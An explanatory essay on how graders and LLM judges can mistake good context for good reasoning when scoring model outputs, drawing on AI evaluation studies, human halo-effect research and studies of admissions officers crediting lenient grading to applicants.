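# When graders mistake good context for good reasoning in model outputs

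## What graders may confuse, and how it would show

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want to know how well a model reasons. Checking its answers against a list of right ones is seldom enough, so a *grader* reads what the model wrote and scores it. The grader may be a person, such as a teacher or a paid annotator, but increasingly it is a second language model, which researchers call a *judge*. Both kinds of grader usually work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each.

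A model's *context* is the material it works from, which includes the prompt and often documents, data or tool results. In many products the context comes from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system first fetches passages relevant to a question and a model then answers from them. A grader who should be scoring the reasoning usually sees this material too, or can guess at it from the answer, and may credit the model for what the documents supplied.

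### The bridge and the wrong sheet

For example, a model helps a haulage firm plan its routes, and its only context is a sheet giving a bridge's weight limit as 20 tonnes. A driver asks whether a lorry that weighs 18 tonnes empty may cross with a 5-tonne load. The model adds 18 and 5, compares 23 with 20, and correctly answers no.

Then somebody mistypes the limit on the sheet as 30 tonnes, though the bridge hasn't changed. The model again adds 18 and 5, compares 23 with 30, and this time answers yes. The answer is wrong and dangerous, but every step of the reasoning is valid, and the model had no second document to check the limit against. A grader who is scoring the reasoning and gives this output a lower mark than the earlier one is penalizing the model for somebody else's typing error.

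*Reasoning quality* is how well each step of an output follows from the context and the earlier steps, whether or not the context is true. The two outputs deserve the same score for it. *Faithfulness* is agreement between an output and the context it should rest on, and both outputs are faithful. The "yes" fails only on *correctness*, which is agreement with the actual bridge. A model that read the wrong sheet but still answered "no", because bridges on that road usually hold about 20 tonnes, would have been correct but unfaithful.

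Some test designers use *counterfactual inputs*, which are contexts deliberately altered to state something false. FaithEval, a test set that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, includes such passages, and *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a text in which wood is magnetic. A model passes if it follows the passage, so FaithEval marks as correct an answer that a test of factual knowledge would mark wrong. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often fail because they fall back on common sense. FaithEval also includes passages that contradict each other, where the model should report the conflict. If the haulage firm's sheet had listed 30 tonnes at the top and 20 at the bottom, a model that ignored the difference would have reasoned badly, and a lower score would be fair.

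Researchers do not all divide the ground this way. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sorted the criteria in use into four:

- groundedness: whether a step is true according to the question and the retrieved evidence;
- validity: whether the step is free of errors, for instance whether it follows from the steps before it;
- coherence: whether the earlier steps have supplied what this one presupposes;
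- utility: whether the step helps to reach the correct answer.

On the wrong sheet, the model's limit of 30 tonnes is grounded and its comparison is valid. Utility is the difficult criterion. If the answer key has "no", none of the model's steps help to reach it, so a grader who correctly applies a rubric that counts utility as part of reasoning will mark the model down for the typing error. A grader who judges one criterion well may not judge another well. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for a range of automated evaluators on commonsense questions and found that performance at judging groundedness correlated only weakly with performance at judging validity.

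In this literature, "faithfulness" can also mean that a written chain of reasoning is a true record of what the model relied on internally. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. It calls a chain valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, so a chain that starts from a false premise can still be valid. The paper also objects to any definition of reasoning that requires an internal model of the world, because it mixes up "the information a system has with the computation it performs". The grader who marks down the wrong "yes" makes much the same mistake. The paper calls for mechanical checks where possible (a calculator would be enough for the bridge) and treats rubric scores as weaker evidence.

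*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses a rubric in which a judge gives 0 or 1 for the answer the model selected and, separately, 0 to 5 for the logical validity, coherence, relevance and completeness of its reasoning. Keeping the two marks apart is sensible, but a 4 goes to reasoning that is mostly "correct", and a 2 to reasoning with, among other faults, substantial "unsupported claims". The rubric leaves unclear whether the reasoning should be judged against the context the model was given or against the facts. A judge that takes "correct" to mean "true" will give the wrong-sheet output a low mark.

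### Three reasons for a higher score

Suppose that a grader's scores for reasoning go up whenever the model gets better context. That alone does not convict the grader.

The reasoning may really have improved. Perhaps the model overlooked the 5-tonne load when it was in a footnote on page nine, but added the two weights when a tidier sheet listed them side by side. The steps are then better and deserve the higher score. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much good material can help a model, without using judges. The study gave two models 500 questions from HaluEval, a public question set with supporting knowledge for each item, and counted an answer as correct if it contained or implied the reference answer.

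| Material given to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.446 |
| Half of the supporting knowledge | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| All of it | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Knowledge belonging to another question | 0.200 | 0.204 |

A grader who prefers outputs based on better context will therefore often be right that those outputs are better. But the figures are counts of correct answers, and a model can copy a correct answer from a passage, so higher figures don't show that the models reasoned better.

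When a model copies an answer from its context, a grader can make the *attribution error*, which is crediting or blaming a performer for a result the situation produced. If the bridge sheet had an extra line giving the lorry's loaded weight as 23 tonnes, the model could write 23 and get the mark for an addition that whoever wrote the sheet had already done. In the HaluEval figures, Llama got 0.926 of its answers right with all the material and Haiku got 0.446 with none, so anyone who attributed those scores to the models alone would pick Llama, the weaker one.

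Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. A firm that runs an assistant over its own manuals mostly wants right answers, so it can fairly credit the whole system when better retrieval produces them. It becomes an error when the firm uses the same score to choose between two models, or when a developer uses it to claim that its model reasons better than a rival's. For those uses, the score should measure the model alone, with the contribution of the retrieved passages removed.

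In the *halo effect*, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920, a grader's impression of one attribute shifts their rating of another that hasn't changed. Suppose a model works once from a sheet stamped by the bridge authority and once from a scribbled note with the same figures, and writes the same steps word for word. If the grader gives the reasoning 5 with the stamped sheet and 4 with the note, the extra point is for the stamp. The stamp is a fair reason to trust the *answer* more, but it has no bearing on whether the steps, such as adding 18 and 5 to get 23, are correct.

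All three can operate at once, and the total score doesn't show which are present. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the steps changed, and whether the model worked out a given step itself or the context supplied it.

### What the model had and what the grader sees

Any experiment must also distinguish the context the model had from the context the grader has, since the two can differ. Suppose four graders judge the output from the wrong sheet, "the limit is 30, the total is 23, so yes".

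A grader without any sheet can check the addition and the comparison but cannot tell whether the model read the 30 somewhere or made it up. To a grader whose sheet has been corrected to 20, the model seems to have misread a plain figure, so the grader takes off marks for a number the model copied exactly. A grader with the same wrong sheet as the model can follow each step and score the reasoning fairly, but cannot tell that the answer is false. The last grader has the wrong sheet and a *reference answer*, a model answer or known correct answer for comparison, which here is "no". This grader has everything the job requires, but is also most at risk of mistaking bad context for bad reasoning, because it has to give full marks for steps that it knows lead to a false and dangerous answer.

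*Blinding*, the practice of withholding from a grader information that should not affect the score, has drawbacks, as the grader without a sheet shows, even though it looks like the obvious remedy. Kumar and colleagues distinguish a blind judge, which sees the output without the material the output had to respect, from an informed judge, which sees both. The judges in *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) score a model's reasoning about a search query without seeing the documents, and the paper acknowledges that the scores measure "perceived content quality" with no check on the facts. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), which studies chess, gives its judges a chess engine's analysis along with the reasoning. The same score therefore measures different things in the two set-ups.

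*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates the two contexts. A model answered a question in one to three sentences, read six replies from invented people, and then answered again. The six replies were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. Judges rated the model's second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the replies and once after seeing them. Since the answer is identical both times, a systematic difference between the ratings comes from the judge.

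The replies changed what the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average probability that an answer endorsed the wrong claim, as estimated by a classifier, rose from 14.2% without replies to 32.6% after six wrong ones. The replies also changed the ratings of answers that had stayed the same, but the direction varied among the six judges. Mistral-7B rated answers higher when shown correct replies and lower when shown wrong ones, which is consistent with a halo effect. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

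This is good evidence that what a judge sees can shift a score by itself, but weaker evidence that the shift is an error. The judges were rating factual quality, not reasoning, and the replies carried information about the facts. A judge that reads six correct replies next to a wrong answer has good reason to lower its rating. The analysis does not separate this legitimate use of the replies from influence unrelated to their factual content. Most of the judges were also small models, and stronger ones may behave differently. Still, the split in direction suggests that good context won't always raise a score, and some graders may mark an answer *down* because it looks worse next to good surroundings.

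### The confusion in four cells

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient when it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, and explicitly allows that answer to be incorrect. The wrong bridge sheet is sufficient by this definition. A sheet that gave the weights of the lorry but no limit for the bridge would be insufficient, and a careful model would decline to answer from it. Context can therefore be poor because it is false or because it is insufficient. In the table below, it is false.

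The scores are invented marks out of 5 for reasoning quality, given by an imaginary grader who knows the bridge's true weight limit. The sound method adds the load to the lorry's weight and compares the total with the limit, while the flawed method compares only the lorry's 18 tonnes.

| Invented scores for reasoning | Good context (limit of 20 tonnes, true) | Poor context (limit of 30 tonnes, false) |
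|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 5 (answers no) | 3 (answers yes) |
| Flawed reasoning | 3 (answers yes) | 1 (answers yes) |

Each column compares two methods on the same sheet, and the score should reflect the two-point difference between them. Each row compares one method on two sheets, so its two scores should be equal. The two-point difference within each row is the confound, an outside influence mixed into the measurement.

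The damage is clearest when only one of the two, the reasoning or the sheet, is good. Flawed reasoning from the true sheet gets a 3, and so does sound reasoning from the false one. If two developers each reported one of those scores, their models would look equally good, even though one model forgets the load and matched the other's score only because its sheet was accurate.

The bottom row also helps test a rival explanation. In the top row, changing the sheet turns a true answer into a false one, so the grader might be reacting to the answer and hardly looking at the sheet. In the bottom row, the model answers yes both times and is wrong both times, so a gap there cannot come from the truth of the answer.

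Real outputs rarely fit the cells this neatly. A model given a different sheet tends to write a different text, so the rows also partly reflect real improvement. Getting a usable estimate requires choosing carefully what to hold fixed.

### What depends on these scores

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that its scores are evidence about what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks, or standard test sets, from conferences up to 2024. Of these, 18.5% tested reasoning. Judges did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%, and human raters in 13.0%. Among other things, the review recommends measuring the intended phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Its examples are mostly faults in the tasks, such as a strict output format that a model fails to follow, or a common-sense question that also tests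 what the model knows. It advises testing such knowledge separately first and adjusting the scores. When a grader confuses context with reasoning, the score also measures something besides the intended phenomenon, but the fault is in the marking, so a better task will not remove it. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a bias of half a point could decide a ranking without anyone noticing.

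Researchers often defend a judge by citing a small *judge–human gap*, the judge's score minus the human score for the same output. A small gap doesn't rule out this confusion, because if people give extra marks for a good sheet, a judge that matches them perfectly will too.

Guerra and colleagues note that judges' scores now help rank models on public leaderboards and decide which ones are ready for release, and that they also serve as rewards in training. They warn that a judge used in training may pass its own dependence on context to the model being trained. A model that lost marks whenever its documents were wrong, however well it had worked from them, might learn to doubt documents that are right.

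## How one impression colours other ratings in human marking

Early evidence that one impression affects other ratings comes from the US Army. A rating plan by the psychologist Walter Dill Scott required superiors to give each officer separate marks for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and personal qualities, which meant character. Superiors had emphatic instructions to estimate each of the four independently. Thorndike (1920) examined the marks and concluded that they had not done so.

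### Marks that agree too well

One rater marked 137 aviation cadets. His marks for intelligence correlated .51 with his marks for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of marks are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly.) For three more raters, the marks for physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, repeats the cadet figures to show what happens when a judge distinguishes poorly between unrelated abilities.

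Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". They look too high because a cadet's build has little to do with his mind, and because careless marking should weaken a correlation. They look too even because some of these qualities are more closely related than others. Intelligence should correlate much more strongly with leadership than with physique, but the correlations were .58 and .51. Thorndike thought that raters saw each man as rather good or rather inferior in general, and let that feeling colour each separate mark.

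Marks for different traits can correlate without one impression colouring another. The fitter cadets may really have been cleverer, or the raters may have had tastes that happened to coincide. A football player may like hearty men and also think brawn handsome, while a drama student may like wit and find a lean face attractive. Each would give matching marks for likeability and looks, though neither judgement had influenced the other. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who give this example in *The Halo Effect*, argued that such correlations don't establish that the effect exists. To show that it does, a researcher has to hold the person fixed and change the impression.

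### The same man, warm and cold

To test whether one impression of a person colours other ratings, Nisbett and Wilson used two videotapes of the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. In both he answered the same questions about teaching for about seven minutes. On one tape he was warm and said he enjoyed the give and take of class discussion. On the other he was cold and explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of the 118 students, all from introductory psychology at the University of Michigan, saw one of the tapes. They believed the study was about whether short interviews produce the same ratings of a teacher as a whole term of classes.

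On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm instructor averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. The students then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating". A substantial majority of those who saw the warm tape found his appearance appealing, while a similar share of those who saw the cold tape found the same man's appearance irritating. The groups split the same way on his mannerisms. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

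To check whether he had simply smiled more on the warm tape, Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two, so the difference in the original ratings came from what he said and how he said it. The silent tapes couldn't test the accent, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that he could conceivably have spoken with a milder one when playing the warm part, so the accent result is the least secure of the three.

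The students were unaware that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most denied it when asked. Those who had seen the cold tape tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Many kept denying the effect when the experimenters pressed them afterwards, some of them heatedly. One young woman insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance."

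Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak and a strong version of the effect. In the weak version, people fill in what they don't know, as when they see a photograph of an attractive stranger and guess that she is kind. In the strong version, they change their judgement of something they could have assessed by itself. The instructor's face was on the screen throughout, so the result is evidence for the strong version. This version is also more troubling for graders of models, because a grader who has the bridge sheet and the model's sums has everything needed to check the steps and could still be swayed.

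This carries over only in part. "Irritating" describes the student's own reaction, and a student who finds an accent more irritating in somebody unpleasant is not obviously mistaken. There is much less room for feeling in judging whether 18 and 5 make 23. A halo effect would probably distort a mark for arithmetic less than a mark for mannerisms, with a mark for something like "coherence of argument" in between.

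### When good qualities really do go together

Psychologists call the real correlation between people's qualities *true halo*, and the extra correlation that raters add *illusory halo* or *halo error*. William Cooper's 1981 review helped to establish this distinction, which also applies to model outputs. A model that reads its documents carefully probably reasons carefully too, so even a perfect grader's marks for the two should rise together.

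Researchers try to separate the real correlation between qualities, called true halo, from rating error by subtraction. They film performances in which they know how strongly the qualities are correlated, ask people to rate the performances, and count any extra correlation in the ratings as error. This has worked less well than hoped. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (Murphy and Reynolds, 1988) used sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo and found that it had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings. Only extreme differences between the tapes produced reliable differences in the marks. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the true correlation was small.

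Several other studies found that qualities were less correlated in the ratings than in the performances themselves. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) set out to explain this "negative" halo error. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found no relationship between the amount of true halo, meaning the actual correlation between qualities, and the amount of halo error. Knowing the actual correlation therefore doesn't reveal how much the rater has added. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review, proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had separated true halo from illusory halo.

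That advice applies to anyone who audits a judge by correlating its scores. If a judge's marks for "use of documents" and "reasoning" correlate at .7, this might be a halo effect, or the models that use documents well might also reason well.

Another line of work asks how the error comes about. In 1990 Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance compared three causal models of it, each of which is a different path from what the rater sees to the mark:

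- *General impression*: whole performance → overall impression → every mark. A grader finds the haulage model's answer impressive and raises the mark for reasoning along with all the others.
- *Salient dimension*: one striking quality → marks for the other qualities. A grader notices that the answer cites an official source, and the mark for reasoning follows.
- *Inadequate discrimination*: evidence about one quality → marks for several, because the rater doesn't keep the qualities apart. A grader who takes "valid" and "true" to mean the same thing counts the false 30-tonne limit against both.

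The remedy depends on the cause. If one striking feature is to blame, a marking scheme can hide that feature. Hiding it helps less if the grader has never grasped the difference between two criteria and needs a better rubric or some training. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, found the general impression model the most defensible of the three. Because the type of error might still depend on the setting, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal Models of Halo Rater Error*, tried to construct rating situations that would favour different models. Three years later, Solomonson and Lance still called general impression the prevailing model. Most of this research concerns ratings of people at work, however, and people marking essays may behave differently.

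### Marks for written work

In 1974, David Landy and Harold Sigall tested whether an author's looks affect how people rate an essay. Sixty male students each rated either a well-written essay or a poor one for quality, from 1 to 9. The essay came with a photograph of an attractive woman as the supposed author, a photograph of an unattractive woman, or no photograph. The good essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive author, 5.9 with the unattractive one and 6.6 with no photograph. The gap between the two photographs was wider for the poor essay, which averaged 5.2 with the attractive author and 4.7 with no photograph.

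Nisbett and Wilson point out that the photograph's effect on the essay ratings isn't strictly a halo effect, since the photograph changed a single attribute of the writer and the students were rating something she had produced. That makes it more relevant to grading models, because the grader also scores a product and the unwanted influence also comes from outside it. The students had the whole essay in front of them, so they didn't need to guess its quality from a face.

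In 2013, John Malouff and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary teaching. University graders watched a student give either a good or a poor oral presentation, then marked unrelated written work by the same student. The written work was identical for everyone, but graders who had watched the good presentation gave it higher marks. In 2016, Malouff and Einar Thorsteinsson pooled about twenty experiments on bias in grading. Irrelevant knowledge about a student, such as ethnic background, looks or poor earlier work, shifted marks by roughly a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a little over 3 points, enough to move many students across a grade boundary.

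The graders in these experiments scored the general quality of written work, and none of the experiments isolates reasoning. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one feature of a text affects the marks for another. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these. In a 2021 experiment by Jansen and colleagues, teachers marked essays by learners of English in two versions, one well spelled and one badly spelled. The spelling changed the marks for five other criteria, including how well the writer had supported the arguments, even though the arguments were the same in both versions.

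A rubric doesn't necessarily stop one impression from colouring other ratings. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) gave markers two graduate-level texts. One had clean grammar and spelling but didn't address the required content, and the other had the required content but poor mechanics. Even with a rubric, markers rated the content of the first highly and the content of the second low. In a 2020 study by Vögelin and colleagues, an essay's organization affected its marks on every other criterion, and the effect was stronger when the essay was weak overall. Landy and Sigall's photographs also made a larger difference to the marks for the weaker essay. Perhaps markers rely more on a general impression when they find little to reward in a text.

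### Two hundred trainee teachers

In all these experiments, researchers altered a small number of texts, so the results might depend on which texts they chose. Trüb and colleagues instead used 34 unaltered stories by beginners aged about 12 or 13, who were in their fourth year of English. Each child had invented an ending to a picture story about a family meal.

Two hundred trainee primary teachers each marked four of the stories, chosen at random, on nine five-point scales. Of these trainees, 77% had never assessed an English text before.

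The study used the marks of two experienced and intensively trained experts as its measure of the stories' actual quality. It then used the experts' marks for all nine criteria together to predict the trainees' marks for one. If the experts rate two stories as equal in everything except vocabulary, but trainees give the story with the richer vocabulary a better mark for grammar, then vocabulary has influenced the grammar mark. Children who know more words also tend to write better grammar, which is the true halo that complicated the earlier research. The calculation accounts for this by holding the experts' other marks constant.

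The table gives the main results. A figure of .24 means that the trainees' mark rises by .24 of a standard deviation when the experts' mark for the quality at the top of the column rises by one standard deviation and their other marks stay the same. Figures with an asterisk remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What the trainees were marking | Effect of that quality itself | Effect of vocabulary | Effect of spelling |
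|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative effect | .01 | .14 | .14* |
| Level of detail | .21* | .17* | .14* |
| Coherence | .13* | .15* | .12 |
| Cohesion (links between sentences) | .28* | .23* | .21* |
| Complexity of grammar | .16 | .32* | .22* |
| Correctness of grammar | .10 | .24* | .27* |
| Vocabulary | .40* | n/a | .28* |
| Spelling | .39* | .26* | n/a |
| Punctuation | .45* | .20* | .13* |

A perfect marker would have high figures in the first column and zeros in the other two. The trainees came closest to this when marking punctuation. Their marks for grammar depended more on spelling and vocabulary than on grammar itself. Their marks for coherence, the criterion here most relevant to reasoning, depended about equally on vocabulary and coherence.

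The grammar result raises a concern about validating graders by their agreement with experts. The trainees' marks for correct grammar correlated at .50 with the experts' marks, but the experts' grammar marks no longer significantly predicted the trainees' once the other eight qualities were included in the calculation. Good grammar, good spelling and a wide vocabulary tend to occur in the same stories, so a marker can agree with an expert about grammar while mostly looking at something else. A language-model judge could match human marks for reasoning in the same way if outputs with good reasoning also tended to come from good documents.

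The size of these effects is uncertain because the method treats the experts' marks as the truth. Trüb and colleagues looked for signs of halo in those marks and found none, but the experts didn't agree perfectly. Where their grammar marks are inexact, their vocabulary marks can reflect some of the real influence of grammar. The claim that trainees ignored grammatical complexity is also shaky, since the figure of .16 is about three times its standard error and misses significance only because the correction for multiple tests is strict. Some of the leakage may be legitimate, because a reader who can't decipher the spelling will miss part of the story's effect. Trained markers might well do better than these trainees.

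### What anonymity can and cannot hide

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from their students' denials that graders can't notice a halo and correct for it, so a warning may not be enough. They saw this as a reason for blind review, since even virtuous and disinterested people are poor judges of their own independence. Landy and Sigall's students who saw no photograph were in effect marking anonymous work, so the writer's looks couldn't affect their marks. Removing the student's name should likewise prevent the halo effect seen in Malouff's graders, provided the marker doesn't recognize the work.

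Results from real universities are less encouraging. In 2017, Daniel Hinton and Helen Higson analysed twelve years of university marks and found that introducing anonymous marking had a negligible effect on the gaps between demographic groups, which were already fairly small. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because a lecturer may favour one student for a good presentation and mark down another for a poor one. If both students belong to the same group, the two errors cancel in the group's average, so anonymous marking could remove both without changing the gap between groups. Testing this would require comparing individual students' marks with and without names.

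The study of trainee teachers shows that anonymity can't remove everything that might colour a marker's ratings. The trainees marked stories by children they had never met, and the researchers had typed the stories so that handwriting couldn't influence anyone. But the spelling mistakes had to stay in, because spelling was one of the nine things the trainees marked.

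## Admissions officers who credited easy grading to the applicant

Admissions officers can't ignore a college's grading standards the way a marker should ignore a photograph of the author, because a grade means little until they know how easy it was to get. Similarly, a grader of model outputs has to read the bridge sheet to tell whether a step follows from it. Both then have to take the effect of the context out of the score. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested how well experienced professionals do this. It is the closest human parallel to a grader who mistakes good context for good reasoning, although its evaluators judged ability and past success, not reasoning.

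### Subtracting the situation

Psychologists call the attribution error the *correspondence bias* when people make it about somebody's lasting character. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) described four mechanisms that could produce it.

The best-known demonstration is a quiz that Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran in 1977. They randomly assigned people to be quizmasters, contestants or observers. The quizmasters wrote hard questions from their own general knowledge, and the contestants failed most of them. Observers judged the quizmasters to be more knowledgeable, although anyone who picks the topics has a large advantage. Swift and colleagues object that the observers couldn't measure this advantage. It is sensible to conclude that a contestant who misses easy questions knows less. To correct for the roles, observers would have needed to know how many questions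 the average contestant gets right, and nobody had told them.

Swift and colleagues therefore gave their evaluators that kind of number. The correct method is then a subtraction:

ability = performance − ease of the situation

The paper's example is a figure-skating judge who always scores 0.2 points higher than the rest of the panel. Subtracting 0.2 from that judge's score gives the score the skater deserved.

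### Nine applicants for four places

The first study involved 23 members of the undergraduate admissions office at a selective American university, with over five years' experience on average. Each played a member of the admissions committee for a master's programme in business and read about nine fictional applicants. The applicants' colleges had average grades of about 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6 out of 4.0. At each level, one applicant's grade was 0.3 below the college's average, one was at the average and one was 0.3 above it. The instructions stated that all the colleges were of similar quality and selectivity. Every application gave the applicant's grade, the college's average and the difference between the two. After rating each applicant, the staff chose four of the nine.

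A correct evaluator would compare each applicant's grades with the average at their college. Applicant A has a 2.7 at a college where the average is 2.4, and applicant B has a 3.3 where the average is 3.6.

- A: 2.7 − 2.4 = +0.3
- B: 3.3 − 3.6 = −0.3

Strictly, the evaluator should also divide each applicant's difference from the college average by the spread of grades there, because a lead of 0.3 means more where grades lie close together. If both colleges have a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Swift and colleagues later found among real applicants, A is 0.75 standard deviations above their college's average and B is 0.75 below theirs. If grades also follow a bell curve, A did better than about 77% of classmates and B better than about 23%. Because the colleges are equally good, A is clearly the stronger applicant.

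The staff admitted A 26% of the time and B 30%. With 23 people, that is six votes for A and seven for B, so the reversal depends on one person's vote. The shortfall from the correct answer is much larger, as the last row of this table shows. A correct evaluator would admit the three applicants who were above average and give the fourth place to one of the three who were average.

| College's average grade | Applicant 0.3 below average | Applicant at average | Applicant 0.3 above average |
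|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (strict) | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 (lenient) | 30% | 91% | 96% |
| Correct evaluator, any college | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The admissions staff did take some account of the colleges' average grades. Two applicants had a grade of about 3.3, but the staff admitted the one from the college with a 3.0 average 87% of the time and applicant B 30% of the time. If the staff had considered only the applicants' own grades, those two rates would match.

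Judging from the percentages, the staff removed roughly half of the advantage of lenient grading. Each extra tenth of a point above the college's average raised an applicant's chance of admission by about ten percentage points. Each extra tenth in the average itself, which should have made no difference, raised it by about five. If the staff had ignored the averages, both increases would have been about ten. Swift and colleagues make the stronger claim that coming from a lenient college helped as much as being above average, but that comparison depends on their design, in which college averages differed by up to 1.2 points and applicants' standing relative to those averages by only 0.6.

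When asked afterwards how important a college's average is compared with the applicant's own grade, the staff gave a mean answer close to "equally important", which is correct. They apparently knew the rule but only partly applied it. This fits incomplete correction, one of the four explanations Gilbert and Malone discuss, in which people first credit the person, quickly and without effort, and then adjust too little.

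### Were the grades evidence of ability?

An admissions officer might reply that colleges with high grades have better students, and they often do. Among the colleges in Swift and colleagues' fourth study, average grades correlated .62 with the quality score from *US News*, a magazine that ranks colleges. In the first study, only the instruction that the colleges were similar ruled this out, and people with years of experience may not have believed it. Swift and colleagues think the effects were too large to be explained by such disbelief, but a professional could well doubt that a college with an average grade of 2.4 is as good as one with an average of 3.6.

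In the second study, 129 executives with an average of 18 years of work experience imagined that they ran an airline and were deciding which of twelve airport managers to promote. Over the five years before the managers arrived, about 85% of flights left on time at half of the airports and about 70% at the other half. Under the new managers, each airport's on-time rate fell by 5 percentage points, stayed the same or rose by 5 points. On a seven-point scale, the executives rated managers at the historically more punctual airports about half a point higher than managers who had made the same change at the less punctual ones.

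That is an error, but a much smaller one. By the same rough calculation, the executives removed about 85% of the advantage of an easy airport. On average, they also rated every manager who had improved an airport above every manager who had only kept one steady, whichever airports they had run. An easy airport therefore helped a manager only against others with the same record of change.

Swift and colleagues raise another possible defence of these ratings: improving on 85% may be more impressive than improving on 70%. Going from 85% to 90% removes a third of the late flights, while going from 70% to 75% removes a sixth. By that logic, a manager who let an airport slip from 85% to 80% did more harm than one who let it slip from 70% to 65%, but the executives rated the first manager higher, 3.54 against 3.09.

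The third study removed any link between lenient grading and ability by assigning the grading standards at random. Participants recruited online, 156 of whom remained in the analysis, looked at six contestants who had guessed people's weights from photographs. For three contestants, a guess counted as right if it was within 4 pounds, and for the other three, if it was within 30. Participants knew the standards and that they had been assigned at random. They also saw every guess next to the true weight, in green if it counted as right and in red if it didn't. They then picked three contestants for a second round, in which everyone's guesses had to be within 10 pounds, and earned a lottery ticket for each right answer their contestants gave.

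Of the contestants participants picked, 81% came from the lenient group. Lenient grading could not be a sign of ability, because contestants got it by chance. Of the four studies, this one is also the closest to grading reasoning, because participants could see each guess and check how far off it was. Most seem to have counted green answers instead.

However, the mistake made little difference to second-round scores. The chosen contestants got 3.56 out of ten right, while the three most accurate ones got 3.67. Participants received 50 cents for a survey that took about seven and a half minutes, and Swift and colleagues accept that more time and motivation might have reduced or eliminated the bias.

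### Real applications

For the fourth study, Swift and colleagues obtained records of 56,796 applicants to four selective American business schools between 1999 and 2009. They excluded graduates of foreign institutions, whose grades weren't comparable, and found average grades for 198 American colleges. Their main analysis, of 17,504 applicants, estimated how a college's average grade and an applicant's grades relative to that average each affected the chance of moving up from rejection to the waiting list, or from the waiting list to admission. It controlled for test scores, work experience, the college's reputation, the year and the business school, among other factors.

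The two effects were almost equal, with coefficients of 1.56 for the applicant's lead and 1.60 for the college average. An evaluator who corrected for easy grading would have given the college average a coefficient near zero, while one who took grades at face value would have weighted the two equally. The schools therefore seem not to have discounted for easy grading at all. A college average 0.17 points higher (one standard deviation) raised an applicant's odds of moving up by 31%.

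This is weaker evidence of an error than the experiments provide. Officers can't discount for a college average they don't know, and the 23 staff in the first study estimated that they have it for only 61.5% of candidates. The effect persisted among graduates of the top quarter of colleges, whose standards officers probably know best, but it depended on what else the calculation included. When Swift and colleagues added interview scores, which halved the sample, the figures were 1.06 for the lead and 0.88 for the average. In one version without the year and the business school, the college average had no statistically significant effect. Swift and colleagues also acknowledge that colleges with high grades may be better in ways that none of the measures captured.

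### Who collected the data, and who has repeated the work

Francesca Gino is one of the paper's four authors. In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed her on administrative leave and asked for the retraction of four other articles she had co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors then set up Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for each of her papers.

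For all four studies in the 2013 paper, the Many Co-Authors record gives the answer "No" to the question of whether Gino was involved in collecting the data. It gives the same answer for a forerunner from 2010, in which the same four researchers reported three experiments where evaluators favoured people whose high scores came from lenient grading. Messages from the authors add that, according to their records, Gino neither collected nor analysed the data, and that they have no reason to doubt it. (The two messages appear to have changed places, as each refers to the other paper.)

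This is reassuring, but all the answers come from Don Moore, a founder of the project and co-author of both papers. The other two co-authors gave no information, and Moore left blank the questions about whether he had the raw data and could reproduce the results. The project warns readers that it has not vetted any of the answers, so work by other people matters more than usual.

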